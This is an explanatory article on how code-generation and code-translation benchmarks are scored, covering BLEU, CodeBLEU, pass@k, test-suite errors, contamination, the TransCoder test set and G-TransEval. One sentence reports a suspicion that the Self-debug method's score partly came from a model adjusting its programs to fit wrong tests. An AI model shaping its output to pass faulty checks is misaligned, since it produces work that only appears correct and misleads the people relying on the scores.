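# Building benchmarks for code models: balanced difficulty categories and unit tests

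## How code models are scored by running their output

A benchmark for code models, which are language models that write programs, is a set of programming tasks with a way of deciding whether a model's program is right. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and companies quote the scores when they release a new model. Most benchmarks now check a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. The score depends partly on which inputs the benchmark's makers chose and how many easy and hard tasks they included.

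### Two tasks, and what an item contains

In code generation, the model gets a description in ordinary language and writes a program that fits it. In code translation, it gets a working program and a target programming language, and writes a program in that language that does the same thing. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering*, write both tasks as mappings from these inputs, plus a context such as the available libraries, to a program.

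When a task starts from a source program, benchmark builders can find the right answer for any input by running the program and recording its output. A description in words usually leaves some behavior unspecified, such as what a function should return for an empty list, so someone has to decide whether a test may cover it.

Each task in a benchmark, called an item, consists of a prompt, a reference solution (a program that the makers accept as correct) and a test suite. The suite is a collection of unit tests, small programs that each run the code on a chosen input and check the result. The model normally gets only the prompt. For example, in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) built 980 items from 11 Python projects. Each prompt contains one function's documentation and the project with that function's body removed, and the reference solution is the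 body that the developers wrote. To find each function's tests, they replaced the function with code that deliberately fails, reran every test in the project and kept the ones that switched from passing to failing.

### Why text overlap misleads

Running code requires some infrastructure, so many earlier studies instead compared the model's text with the text of the reference solution. The usual measure was BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation between human languages. For each length from one to four tokens (names, keywords and symbols), BLEU computes the share of consecutive token sequences in the model's program that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the program is shorter than the reference.

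Here is a two-line reference solution that returns the larger of two numbers:

```
def larger(a, b):
    return a if a > b else b
```

Suppose one model writes the reference solution with the comparison sign flipped, `return a if a < b else b`. This returns the smaller number, so it is wrong whenever the inputs differ. Another model writes `return max(a, b)`, which is correct. The wrong program shares 15 of its 16 tokens with the reference, along with 13 of 15 pairs of consecutive tokens, 11 of 14 triples and 9 of 13 runs of four, which gives it a BLEU score of 82 out of 100. The correct program shares 11 of 15 tokens, 8 of 14 pairs, 7 of 13 triples and 6 of 12 runs of four. Its BLEU score is 54, after a small penalty for being shorter than the reference.

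Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to repair this. Their measure is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · weighted BLEU + γ · syntax-tree match + δ · data-flow match

The weighted part gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens. The syntax-tree part compares the grammatical structure of the two programs with the names stripped out, and the data-flow part compares where each variable gets its value. Their motivating example is a function that computes a mean, with `return y` changed to `return x`. BLEU is still 95.47 and the syntax trees match at 100, but the data flow differs. Comparing data flow helps with this kind of mistake but not with the one in `larger`, where the flipped sign changes neither the shape of the tree nor the origin of any value. Liang and colleagues found a similar pair in an existing benchmark, in which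 a line with one wrong number had a CodeBLEU of 76.86 and a correct line with a shorter variable name had 58.06.

In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) measured how well text similarity tracks correctness for one model that turns machine code back into a higher-level form. They generated 1,024 random C programs that each print a checksum of their intermediate values, had the model convert the programs' machine code, and compared the checksums before and after conversion. Among the outputs that compiled, the correlation between text similarity and correctness ranged from −0.13 to 0.35, with CodeBLEU the highest. For code compiled without optimisation, the average CodeBLEU score was 0.84 for correct conversions and 0.85 for incorrect ones. Random C programs are unusual input for a language model, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary code.

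Text-overlap scores agree better with test results when they are used to compare whole models. *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, reports that CodeBLEU broadly follows correctness at that level. Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* that BLEU does not correlate well with correctness, but their results show a similar pattern. BLEU ranks their six directions of translation between C++, Java and Python in the same order as the tests do, although its scores span a narrower range, from 64.6 to 97.0, while the share of correct translations runs from 24.7% to 80.9%.

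It is also easy to find cases where text overlap ranks models wrongly. In *CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark of 115 problems about multithreaded Java programs, the small model zephyr:7b has a higher CodeBLEU than llama3.3:70b (0.531 against 0.514) but solved only 4 problems, compared with 57. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) found that on Python one-liners, none of six such measures reliably matched human graders' choice of the better model when the scores differed by less than five points. Text overlap is therefore only a rough way to compare two very different models, and it is unreliable for assessing a single program.

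### Computational accuracy and pass@k

Instead of text matching, Lachaux and colleagues proposed computational accuracy, the share of translated programs that give the same outputs as the reference on every test input. When their model translated C++ to Java, only 3.1% of its translations were identical to the reference, but 60.9% gave the expected outputs.

Ren and colleagues objected that computational accuracy needs a suitable compiler and computing resources for every language. The objection is fair, and it probably partly explains why researchers have been slow to adopt the metric. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025) reviewed 57 translation studies from 2020 to 2025 in *A Systematic Literature Review on Neural Code Translation*. They found that 24 used BLEU, 18 used CodeBLEU and 17 used computational accuracy. Some work on code generation now uses text overlap in a supporting role. *CodeForge-MA*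 (2026), for instance, uses CodeBLEU as a smooth signal of whether training is stable, but never to choose between models.

For code generation the standard measure is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Models produce their output partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a right program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, had already measured success within a budget of attempts, with a program counting only if it passed both the tests that the system could use and a hidden set. The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw k programs per item and look for a success, but the result then varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew a larger number n, counted the c programs that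 passed, and computed for each item

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all failures. The benchmark's score is the average over all items.

If a model writes n = 10 programs and c = 3 of them pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, which is the share of programs that passed. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to pick five programs from the seven failures and 252 ways to pick five from all ten, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

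Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 directly from the pass rate of 0.30, as 1 − (1 − 0.30)^5 = 0.83, is biased. For example, suppose a model is right half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and we draw two programs. The chances of zero, one and two successes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The direct method gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, so its average is 0.625, which is too low. The formula with combinations gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages to 0.75.

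The choice of k can change which model scores higher. On *CONCUR*, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.8% of the problems with one sample and GPT-4o solved 60.0%. With three samples, GPT-4o was ahead, 82.6% to 79.1%. A high pass@k at large k is useful only if somebody can pick the right program out of the k, which in practice means having the tests. Many papers report only pass@1. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) gives the pass@k formula as the standard metric but generates only one program per item, with the randomness switched off.

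### When the tests are wrong

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same outputs for all possible inputs. As Näumann and colleagues point out, no procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, and a test suite tries only a few inputs. Hence two kinds of error. A false accept is a wrong program that passes the tests. A false reject is a correct program that fails them, usually because a test demands something the prompt never asked for. If the prompt asks for a function called `larger` without naming its parameters, a test that calls `larger(a=5, b=2)` will fail a correct program with parameters `x` and `y`. (Many papers call the two errors false positives and false negatives.)

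The effect on a score is easy to work out. Let p be the true rate, meaning the share of a model's programs that really are correct. Let r be the false-reject rate, the share of correct programs that fail, and a the false-accept rate, the share of wrong programs that pass. Correct programs that pass make up p(1 − r) of the total, and wrong programs that pass make up (1 − p)a, so

observed pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

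With r = 0.05 and a = 0.10 this gives:

| True rate p | Correct and passing | Wrong and passing | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

At a true rate of 0.60, the observed rate is 0.61, even though the tests misjudge 7 programs in every 100. Three correct programs fail and four wrong ones pass, so the errors nearly cancel. They cancel exactly when the true rate p equals a/(a + r), where a is the share of wrong programs that pass and r is the share of correct programs that fail. Here that point is two thirds. The score is too high below it and too low above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same algebra to language models that grade answers.

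A perfect model scores only 1 − r, where r is the fraction of correct programs that the tests reject. As models improve, they write fewer wrong programs for the tests to accept by mistake, so false rejects come to cause most of the scoring errors. Several strong models stuck near 95% may therefore have reached the limit of the tests. Test errors also shrink the differences between models, multiplying them by 1 − r − a, where a is the fraction of wrong programs that the tests accept. If r + a = 0.15, two models that are really 10 points apart appear 8.5 points apart.

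The true rate can be estimated as (observed rate − a)/(1 − r − a), where a is the share of incorrect programs that pass the tests and r is the share of correct programs that fail them. Both a and r have to be estimated by checking a sample of programs by hand. In one setting that Lee and colleagues work through, with a = 0.3, r = 0.1 and an observed rate of 0.3, a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 hand-checked examples. The value of a may also differ between models, because they make different mistakes and some mistakes are easier to catch.

 

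*CONCUR* accepted a program if it compiled and if Java PathFinder, a tool that explores the different orders in which threads can run, reported no fault. Of 2,645 programs from 23 models, 829 passed. A hand check of 115 of those found 9 that were wrong, for example because a thread never stopped properly. That is 8% of the accepted programs checked, which is a different quantity from a. If the same share holds for all 829, about 65 of the roughly 1,880 wrong programs passed, so a was about 3.5%. The hand check covered no rejected programs, so it gives no estimate of r.

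Repeated sampling makes false accepts worse. Suppose every program a model writes for an item is wrong, but each has an independent 10% chance of passing the tests. The model's pass@1 is 0.10, and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41.

### Coverage and mutation score

Benchmark makers borrow measures of a test suite's thoroughness from software testing. One is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test executes. A single test checking that `larger(3, 3)` equals 3 executes both lines of `larger`, so line coverage is 100%. But the version with the flipped sign also passes this test, because returning either input gives 3.

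Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that the tests exercise. When the inputs are 3 and 3, the program takes only the `else` route, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test that `larger(5, 2)` equals 5 raises it to 100% and catches the flipped sign, but a program that always returns `a` still passes both tests.

Mutation score deals with that gap more directly. A tool plants small faults in the reference solution, one at a time, and the score is the share of these altered programs (mutants) that fail at least one test. Changing the final `b` to `a` gives a mutant that passes both tests, so the makers add a third test, which checks that `larger(2, 5)` equals 5. Every mutant that swaps the comparison sign or exchanges a variable now fails at least one test, except the one with `>=`. Testers leave that mutant out of the count because it behaves exactly like the original.

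The suite now has full line coverage, full branch coverage and, for these kinds of fault, a full mutation score. Yet this program passes it:

```
def larger(a, b):
    return a if a*a > b*b else b
```

Coverage and mutation score describe how the tests relate to the reference solution and its close variants, but a model can write code that is wrong in a way unlike any of these variants, such as a version of `larger` that returns −5 when given −5 and 2. A high score therefore does not prove that a suite is sufficient, though a low one is good evidence that it is weak. These measures also don't detect false rejects. A test that calls `larger(a=5, b=2)` runs the reference successfully and counts towards coverage, even though it fails correct solutions that use other parameter names.

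### The mix of items

Even with flawless tests, an overall score is an average weighted by the mix of items. If a benchmark has several categories, the score is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each w is a category's share of the items and each s is the model's pass rate in that category. Chen, Tworek and colleagues print three items from HumanEval, their set of hand-written Python problems, on which one model's chance of passing with a single sample was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If easy, medium and hard categories had those pass rates and equal numbers of items, the overall score would be 0.36. The same model would score 0.74 if the ratio of easy to medium to hard items were 8:1:1, and 0.11 if it were 1:1:8. When two models are strong in different categories, the weights can decide which ranks first.

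Real benchmarks differ in this way. Liang and colleagues sorted items by how much of the surrounding project the reference solution uses. In their set, 26% of the items call functions from other files, compared with 10% in CoderEval, an earlier benchmark of 230 items. A model that handles such calls poorly would score lower on their set for that reason alone.

Contamination means that a benchmark's items or their solutions were in a model's training data. A model can then pass by recalling an answer, so its score overstates how well it would do on new tasks.

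## The TransCoder test set: parallel solutions taken from one website

Lachaux and colleagues, who proposed computational accuracy, also built a set of functions for measuring it, which they needed to test TransCoder, their model for translating between C++, Java and Python. The test set, still in use in 2026, takes its functions from GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes programming problems with solutions in several languages.

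### Why a model trained without pairs needs them for testing

Parallel solutions are programs in different languages that do the same thing. Large collections of them are rare, so Lachaux and colleagues designed TransCoder to learn from each language's code separately, using public projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. One of the main training steps is back-translation, in which the model translates a Python function into C++, even if the translation is poor, and then learns to recover the original Python from that C++. This step needs no parallel solutions because the original function serves as the correct answer.

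Testing with BLEU requires parallel solutions, because BLEU needs a reference solution in the target language. Computational accuracy can do without them, because the source program can supply the expected outputs. Davis (2020) pointed this out in *The test set for the TransCoder system* and guessed that the team used parallel programs to compare their new measure with BLEU. A reference in the target language also lets one script run both functions without converting lists or strings between languages. But the score is only right if the reference does the same thing as the source program.

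### How the tests work

For each function and language, Lachaux and colleagues generated a script that contains the reference, named `f_gold`, and a gap for the model's translation, named `f_filled`. The script runs both on ten inputs. Here is a simplified version with three inputs, for a C++ function that returns `(a + b) / 2` for two whole numbers:

```
def f_gold(a, b):
    return (a + b) // 2

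def f_filled(a, b):
    return (a + b) / 2

inputs = [(3, 4), (10, 6), (7, 7)]
print(sum(f_gold(a, b) == f_filled(a, b) for a, b in inputs))
```

C++ drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers. In Python, `//` does the same for positive numbers, but `/` keeps the fraction. The two functions agree on the second and third inputs, but for 3 and 4 the reference gives 3 and the translation gives 3.5, so the translation fails.

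The team generated the inputs at random, using the parameter types in the Java version. Random inputs can be poor tests. For example, random letters are a poor way to check a translation of the function that decides whether a string of digits represents a number divisible by 13. The team therefore drew some strings from letters, some from digits and some from only 0 and 1. Even with random digits, a program that always answers "no" would pass ten tests of this function about 45% of the time, because about 12 in 13 random numbers are not divisible by 13. To catch such cases, the team checked by hand every script in which the reference gave the same output for all ten inputs.

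The comparison depends on what the function returns. Whole numbers and strings have to match exactly, while decimal numbers only have to be close. If a function changes its arguments instead of returning a value, for example by sorting a list, the script compares the changed arguments. The team removed functions that mainly print text or write to a file.

They put the reference in both places in each script and kept the script only if all the results agreed within 10 seconds. This catches crashes and wrong guesses about Python's types, but it misses errors in the reference because it compares the reference with itself. If `f_gold` in the example had `/` instead of `//`, the script would pass this check and then reject correct translations.

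Reported sizes of the test set differ. Lachaux and colleagues give 852 parallel functions, and Davis found 868 in the published test file. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models in Automated Code Translation*, count 948, of which 568 have tests in at least one language. Of these, 464 have tests in Python, 482 in Java and 467 in C++.

### Missing language features

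Facebook AI Research announced that its TransCoder system correctly translated more than 90% of Java functions to C++. A function counted as correctly translated if any of 25 candidate translations passed the tests. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read through the Java test file to find out what kinds of functions it contained.

He found no class definitions in it. The keyword `class` appears nowhere in the test or validation files for any of the three languages, although classes are the main way of organizing a Java program. He also saw no function that calls another function written by the programmer. The functions call only themselves or standard library functions. The Python versions average about 11 lines. In the Java file, `int` (whole numbers) occurs 4,701 times, compared with 105 for `double` (decimal numbers) and 2 for `try` (error handling).

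Davis then sorted the first 100 Java functions by the features they use. He classed features such as loops, arithmetic and arrays as elementary if a Java course would normally teach them in roughly the first month. He counted quickly by hand and warned that the count might be off by a few.

| Features used | Functions |
|---|---|
| Elementary only | 45 |
| Elementary, plus basic mathematical functions such as `Math.max` | 14 |
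| Elementary, plus recursion (a function calling itself) | 2 |
| Elementary, plus recursion and mathematical functions | 1 |
| More advanced, such as bitwise operations or library data structures | 38 |

Elementary code looks nearly the same in Java and C++. Davis prints a function that sums the diagonals of a grid, and the lines that do the adding are identical in the two languages. TransCoder's results fit this pattern, with 24.7% of its Java-to-C++ translations matching the reference exactly, compared with at most 6.7% in the other five directions. A high Java-to-C++ score therefore partly reflects copying.

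The languages differ much more in how they handle classes, inheritance and memory. Davis thought TransCoder would almost certainly do worse on code with such features, but the test set can't show whether it does. He didn't blame the team for using it, since large collections of parallel programs are hard to find, but he thought they should have described its limits when they announced the system. His counts cover the whole Java file, including functions without tests, so the mix among the tested functions may be somewhat different. The diagonal function, for example, only prints its results, so the team's own rule would exclude it from testing. G-TransEval, a later benchmark, instead classifies translation tasks into four types.

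### Two clean-ups

Davis looked at what the functions contain, not at whether they are right. Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explain-then-Translate*, checked the translations from C++ to Python and found mistakes in more than 25% of the items. They describe five kinds:

| Problem | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Wrong Python reference | over 100 |
| Test demands exact equality where rounding can differ | over 40 |
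| Test compares placeholder values such as `INT_MAX` | 12 |
| Test inputs make no sense for the function | 7 |
| Wrong or non-standard C++ source program | 5 |

More than 60 of the wrong references have `/` where they need `//`, so correct translations that use `//` fail the tests and wrong ones that use `/` pass.

The trouble with exact equality is that computers round decimal numbers. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A translation that adds the same numbers in a different order can therefore fail. Tang and colleagues replaced the exact comparison with this one, where g is the reference's output and f is the translation's:

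|1 − (|g| + 0.0000001) / (|f| + 0.0000001)| < 0.001

This formula, which comes from other scripts in the set, accepts any two outputs whose sizes differ by less than about 0.1%, so 10,000 and 10,001 count as equal. It also ignores the sign, so 5 and −5 count as equal too. The repair removes false rejects, but it can cause some false accepts.

`INT_MAX` is the largest value that an ordinary whole number can take in C++, usually 2,147,483,647. Programmers often use it as a starting value when they search for a minimum. A function that looks for the smallest even number in a list might start from `INT_MAX` and replace it whenever it finds a smaller even number. If the list has no even numbers, the function returns `INT_MAX`. Python's whole numbers have no maximum, so a translator has to choose some other huge value, and no single choice is right. The original test accepts only the value that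 the reference uses. The repaired test also treats two outputs as equal if both are above 100 million.

These repairs raised the score of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that Tang and colleagues used, from 80.8% to 90.0% when it translated directly. Across six ways of prompting it, the gains ranged from 7.0 to 10.4 percentage points.

If every faulty item had rejected all correct programs, a model that translated faithfully could not have scored above 75%. GPT-3.5 originally scored 80.8%, so its programs must have passed many of the faulty items, either because the ten inputs never triggered the fault or because the program made the same mistake as the reference. Self-debug, a method in which a model revises its program after seeing test results, had scored 92.5% on the unrepaired set. Tang and colleagues suspect that part of that score came from adjusting programs to fit wrong tests.

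They also found a problem that their repairs did not address. GPT-3.5 scored lower, at 69.1% on the original set, when it first explained the C++ program in words. Most of the failed translations had the wrong number of parameters. Many of the C++ functions take an array and its length, but a Python list already carries its length, so after an explanation the model tended to write a function that takes only the list. The test passes both arguments, so the program crashes. When the researchers gave the model the function's first line, the gap disappeared (81.7% with an explanation and 81.0% without). These failures are false rejects only if a translation is allowed to change the original parameters.

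Yang and colleagues corrected the test set in all three languages. Four of them, each with more than three years of programming experience, went through it by hand, and two people cross-checked every correction. They found 252 errors: 132 in Python, 58 in Java and 62 in C++. Some references computed something different from their counterparts in the other languages, some programs failed to compile or crashed, and some tests were wrong. If each error affected a different item, 28% of the Python items with tests were faulty, compared with 12% for Java and 13% for C++. The Python figure is close to what Tang and colleagues found. Integer division probably explains much of the difference between the languages, since `/` works the same way in Java and C++ but not in Python.

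On the repaired set, GPT-3.5 scored between 74.9% (Python to Java) and 92.9% (Java to C++). Yang and colleagues report no scores from before the repair. When they reran TransCoder, it scored 27.8% from Java to C++, where Lachaux and colleagues had reported 80.9%. The repairs can't explain such a large drop, because even if all 120 errors in Java and C++ had changed a result, that would be only about a quarter of the 467 items. Something else about the two runs must have differed. Tang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of how repair affects scores, although they cover only one direction.

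### The repaired set in 2026

Tang and colleagues did not use the set for their main experiments, partly because the repaired version was too easy for GPT-3.5. Others have kept using it. *BabelCoder* (2025), which describes a system that translates, tests and repairs code, reports 92.2% from Python to Java with GPT-4o. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026) reports results for a version called TransCoder-Uni, which appears to be the one that Yang and colleagues repaired. In *TransLibEval* (2025), every model tested gave the right outputs for over 78% of the repaired items in almost all language pairs, but did far worse on functions that need third-party libraries. This fits Davis's view that the set omits much of what makes translation hard.

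Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, reused the 568 repaired problems to measure how fast translated programs run. In one example, CodeLlama translated a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The translation passed the original tests in 0.02 seconds but took 11.2 seconds on much larger numbers, while another model's version still took 0.02 seconds. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs that generate demanding inputs, and kept an input only if the C++, Java and Python references all ran on it and gave the same output. This check is better than the one from 2020 because it compares the references with each other, but they applied it only to the new inputs. They still judge correctness by the ten original tests for each problem.

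The final benchmark has 1,000 translation tasks from 357 of the problems. The best of 28 models, Claude 4 with extended reasoning, passed 95.5% of them. This score is not comparable with scores on the full set, because Gong and colleagues dropped every task that no model had solved, including any whose tests reject every answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, passed 90.1%, while OpenAI's o3 passed 85.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only 62.5%. These gaps seem more likely to come from differences in how the models format answers or choose parameters than from how well they translate.

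The test set may also be contaminated. Its solutions were on a public website before 2020, and the set itself has been on GitHub since that year, so any model trained later may have seen the items and their answers. Tang and colleagues found that OpenAI's models could often reproduce an entire program from the set when given only its first line. They suspect that the files' unusual spacing, as in `f_gold ( arr , n )`, helps models recognize them.

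Yang and colleagues looked for contamination by testing GPT-3.5 on 82 C++ programs that students had submitted to a private university system after the model's release. It scored 81.7% when translating them to Python and 80.5% to Java, 5.4 and 1.7 points below its results on the repaired set. The student programs were somewhat longer, and the researchers concluded that the threat from contamination was very limited. That seems too confident, because with 82 programs the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so contamination could have raised the scores by 10 points or had no effect.

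A translation model is always given the source program, so memorization probably matters less here than when a model writes code from a description. Still, a score of 95% in 2026 could reflect good translation, memorized answers or both. Gong and colleagues do not list contamination among their benchmark's limitations. Their demanding inputs are new, but a model that has memorized an efficient solution to one of these old problems will also do well on them.

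## G-TransEval: how a balanced translation benchmark was built

In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation* (2023), Jiao, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University examined how well existing translation benchmarks distinguish between models. They further trained CodeT5, a small code model from 2021, on programs paired with their translations, then counted how many of its outputs were identical to the reference solution.

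| Benchmark | Direction | Identical to the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE | Java to C# | 681 of 1,000 | 68% |
| XLCoST | Java to C++ | 511 of 1,000 | 51% |
| TransCoder test set | Java to C++ | 305 of 948 | 32% |

XLCoST, like the TransCoder test set, consists of solutions from GeeksforGeeks. CodeXGLUE consists of matching functions from open-source projects that exist in both Java and C#, such as the search library Lucene. More than a quarter of CodeXGLUE's pairs handle web requests with the same code and differ from one another only in the name of the request type. This pattern is just as common in the training data, so CodeT5 easily got these pairs right.

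Items that every model solves shrink the differences between models' overall scores. If two models both solve the same 681 items out of 1,000, and one scores ten percentage points higher on the other 319, their overall scores differ by only 3.2 percentage points.

Some of the identical translations may come from memorization, since CodeT5 had trained on XLCoST, which comes from the same website as two of the three test sets. The researchers removed duplicates first, but they admit that near-copies, such as a function with some braces left out, are hard to filter. Memorization would not make the benchmarks much more useful, because an item leaked through the training data is no better at separating models than an easy one.

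Jiao and colleagues also sorted CodeT5's translations by BLEU score. In each benchmark, between 83% and 89% of the translations scored above 80, and fewer than 5% scored below 50. The high-scoring functions were mostly short, with basic data types, arithmetic and simple conditions. Complicated library calls and differences in algorithm appeared mainly in the low-scoring group. They concluded that the benchmarks were biased towards trivial translations, and built G-TransEval, which has 400 items in five languages, sorted into four types.

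### Four types of translation

The types reflect what models translated less accurately. Three of the researchers checked four models' translations of 100 Java functions into C++, rating several aspects separately. On average, the models got 98.5% of keywords and identifiers right and 86.25% of library calls, but only 75.25% of the translations passed their unit tests.

Each type corresponds to a kind of knowledge that the translator needs. The examples here are shortened from the paper.

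| Type | What changes | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: token | Single words or symbols | `int m = INT_MIN;` | `int m = Integer.MIN_VALUE;` |
| 2: syntax | The form of a statement | `for (char x : s) count[x - 'a']++;` | `for (int i = 0; i < s.length(); i++) count[s.charAt(i) - 'a']++;` |
| 3: library | Calls to library functions | `if (st.top().compare(w) == 0) st.pop();` | `if (st.peek().equals(w)) st.pop();` |
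| 4: algorithm | The method of computing the result | `int r = 1; for (int i = 1; i <= n; ++i) r *= i; return r;` | `return n <= 1 ? 1 : n * factorial(n - 1);` |

When a translation needs several kinds of knowledge, the hardest one determines its type. A function with 14 lines of plain arithmetic and one call to `peek` is therefore type 3. A function rewritten with a different algorithm is type 4 even if it uses no library.

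To test the scheme, the researchers sorted the TransCoder test set the same way and found 384 items of type 1, 341 of type 2, 223 of type 3 and none of type 4. TransCoder's computational accuracy was 14.8% lower on type 2 than on type 1, and 42.5% lower on type 3. Copying the Java code unchanged gave a BLEU score of about 90 on type 1. So the first three types are in the right order of difficulty, at least for models of that period translating from Java to C++.

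The boundaries between types are less clear. `INT_MIN` and `Integer.MIN_VALUE` are both defined in standard libraries, and `charAt` is a method of Java's string class, so a strict reader could move the examples for types 1 and 2 into type 3. Two people labeling 400 items will disagree about some of them, but Jiao and colleagues report no agreement figure for the type labels and don't say how many people assigned them. Such figures are common in this field. For instance, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far raters agree beyond chance, for its labels of translation errors.

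A bigger problem with type 4 is that the label describes the reference solution, but a model can translate the program differently. Java has loops too, so a model can translate the factorial loop line by line and pass every test. It needs another method only if the target language lacks a feature the source program uses, such as Python's `zip`, which steps through two lists in parallel. Type 4 covers both cases, but only the second is necessarily hard.

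The reference's algorithm matters much more when the score depends on text overlap. In their conference slides, Jiao and colleagues compare two C++ versions of a function that finds a repeated number. One adds up the array with a library call and the other with a loop. Both versions compute the same thing, but the BLEU score between them is only 41.56.

This may also explain why the researchers report trouble finding type-4 code, although they used HumanEval and write that most of the 164 items in HumanEval-X, a hand-translated version of it, are type 4. Both can be true if the type depends on how closely the person writing the second program follows the first.

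### Three sources and five languages

Jiao and colleagues built the benchmark by collecting programs, translating them by hand, selecting items by type, normalising the style and then writing unit tests.

G-TransEval draws on C++ solutions from GeeksforGeeks, the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, and 25 C# samples from Microsoft's .NET documentation. The C# samples were meant to fill the type 4 category. They demonstrate LINQ, a C# feature for filtering, sorting and grouping collections, which often has no direct counterpart in other languages.

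At most 189 of the final 400 items can come from HumanEval and the .NET samples, so at least 211 come from GeeksforGeeks. G-TransEval is more varied than XLCoST or the TransCoder test set, but more than half of it comes from the same website as those two. All three sources were public, and the researchers acknowledge that models may have seen identical programs in training.

Each of the 400 items started as a program in Python, C++, Java, C# or JavaScript. Two of the researchers independently wrote equivalent code in the other four languages, then discussed any differences until they agreed. The final set needed 1,600 new programs, and the researchers also translated others that they later discarded. With every item in all five languages, they could test translation in 20 directions, for a total of 8,000 tasks.

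No item was originally written in Java or JavaScript. All the Java programs were translated by hand from C++, Python or C#, and people who translate by hand tend to keep the structure of the original. An item's Java and C++ versions are therefore probably more alike than two solutions written separately would be. This makes the parallel solutions easier to check against each other, but may also make the items easier to translate than real code.

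CodeXGLUE has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its programs come from real projects, but a translator has to know, for example, which C# name the developers gave to a particular Java class. A model can learn such names only from parallel code from the same projects, so CodeXGLUE can't fairly test models like TransCoder, which train without parallel programs. G-TransEval mostly requires general knowledge of the languages, so it suits models trained with or without parallel programs, but its results provide little evidence of how a model would perform on a large project.

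### Choosing 400 items

The researchers kept 125 items each of types 1, 2 and 3, and 25 of type 4. They don't say how they chose the items within each type.

This mix lowers the overall score compared with the TransCoder test set. A model that correctly translates 95% of type-1 items, 80% of type 2, 50% of type 3 and none of type 4 would score 79% with the TransCoder mix and 70% with the G-TransEval mix.

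Neither number is right in general. Nobody has shown that the first three types are equally common in the code that companies want to translate, and Jiao and colleagues don't claim that they are. The equal counts mainly provide enough items to measure each of these types separately. With 125 items and a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. The score for Type 4 is much less precise. It has only 25 items, so each is worth four points, and at a pass rate of 50% the margin is about 20 points either way.

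Types are also difficult to assign because each one describes a pair of languages, while an item in G-TransEval exists in five. In the type-3 example, C++ has `top` and Java has `peek`, but C# has `Peek`, so translating from Java to C# only requires capitalizing a letter. A plain counting loop looks the same in C++ and Java, but in Python it becomes `for i in range(n)`, which is a change of syntax.

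Each item should therefore have a separate type for each pair of languages, but the published results suggest that it has only one. In all six directions with detailed scores, every pass rate is a multiple of 1/125 for types 1 to 3 and of 1/25 for type 4. Each type thus seems to have the same number of items in every direction, which would be a strange coincidence if the researchers had labelled the directions separately.

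As a result, type-1 items are probably harder to translate from Java to Python than from Java to C++. CodeT5's results fit this. It passed more than 90% of type-1 items between C++, Java and C#, but less than 90% when one of the two languages was Python or JavaScript. The types are best for comparing models within one translation direction, because comparing a type across directions mixes up the difficulty of the languages with errors in the labels.

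### Style and unit tests

The fourth step was to rename variables and functions according to Google's style guides, mostly by hand. Names affect BLEU and CodeBLEU, so a model trained on GeeksforGeeks code would otherwise have an advantage on references from the same site by imitating its naming conventions.

Jiao and colleagues say that normalisation reduced this advantage. They report that models trained on XLCoST had higher BLEU scores than the two TransCoder models on the TransCoder test set, but lower ones on G-TransEval when translating from Java to C++. Their own results contradict this, since CodeT5 had a higher BLEU score than both TransCoder models in all four types in that direction. The reversal does appear from Java to Python, where TransCoder-ST, a later version of TransCoder, had the highest BLEU scores throughout. Normalisation is a sensible idea, but the evidence that it worked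 is weak, and it makes little difference to scores based on unit tests.

G-TransEval's unit tests are a clear improvement on earlier benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues list CodeXGLUE and XLCoST as having no unit tests, and only about half of the TransCoder items had them. Two of the researchers independently wrote tests for every G-TransEval item, and all the co-authors discussed and checked them. They then ran all the reference solutions on the tests.

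This last check is stronger than the one Lachaux and colleagues used, which compared each reference with itself. It requires five programs in five languages to give the expected output. A Python reference that uses `/` where it needs `//`, a common fault in the TransCoder set, would fail unless every division in the tests left no remainder.

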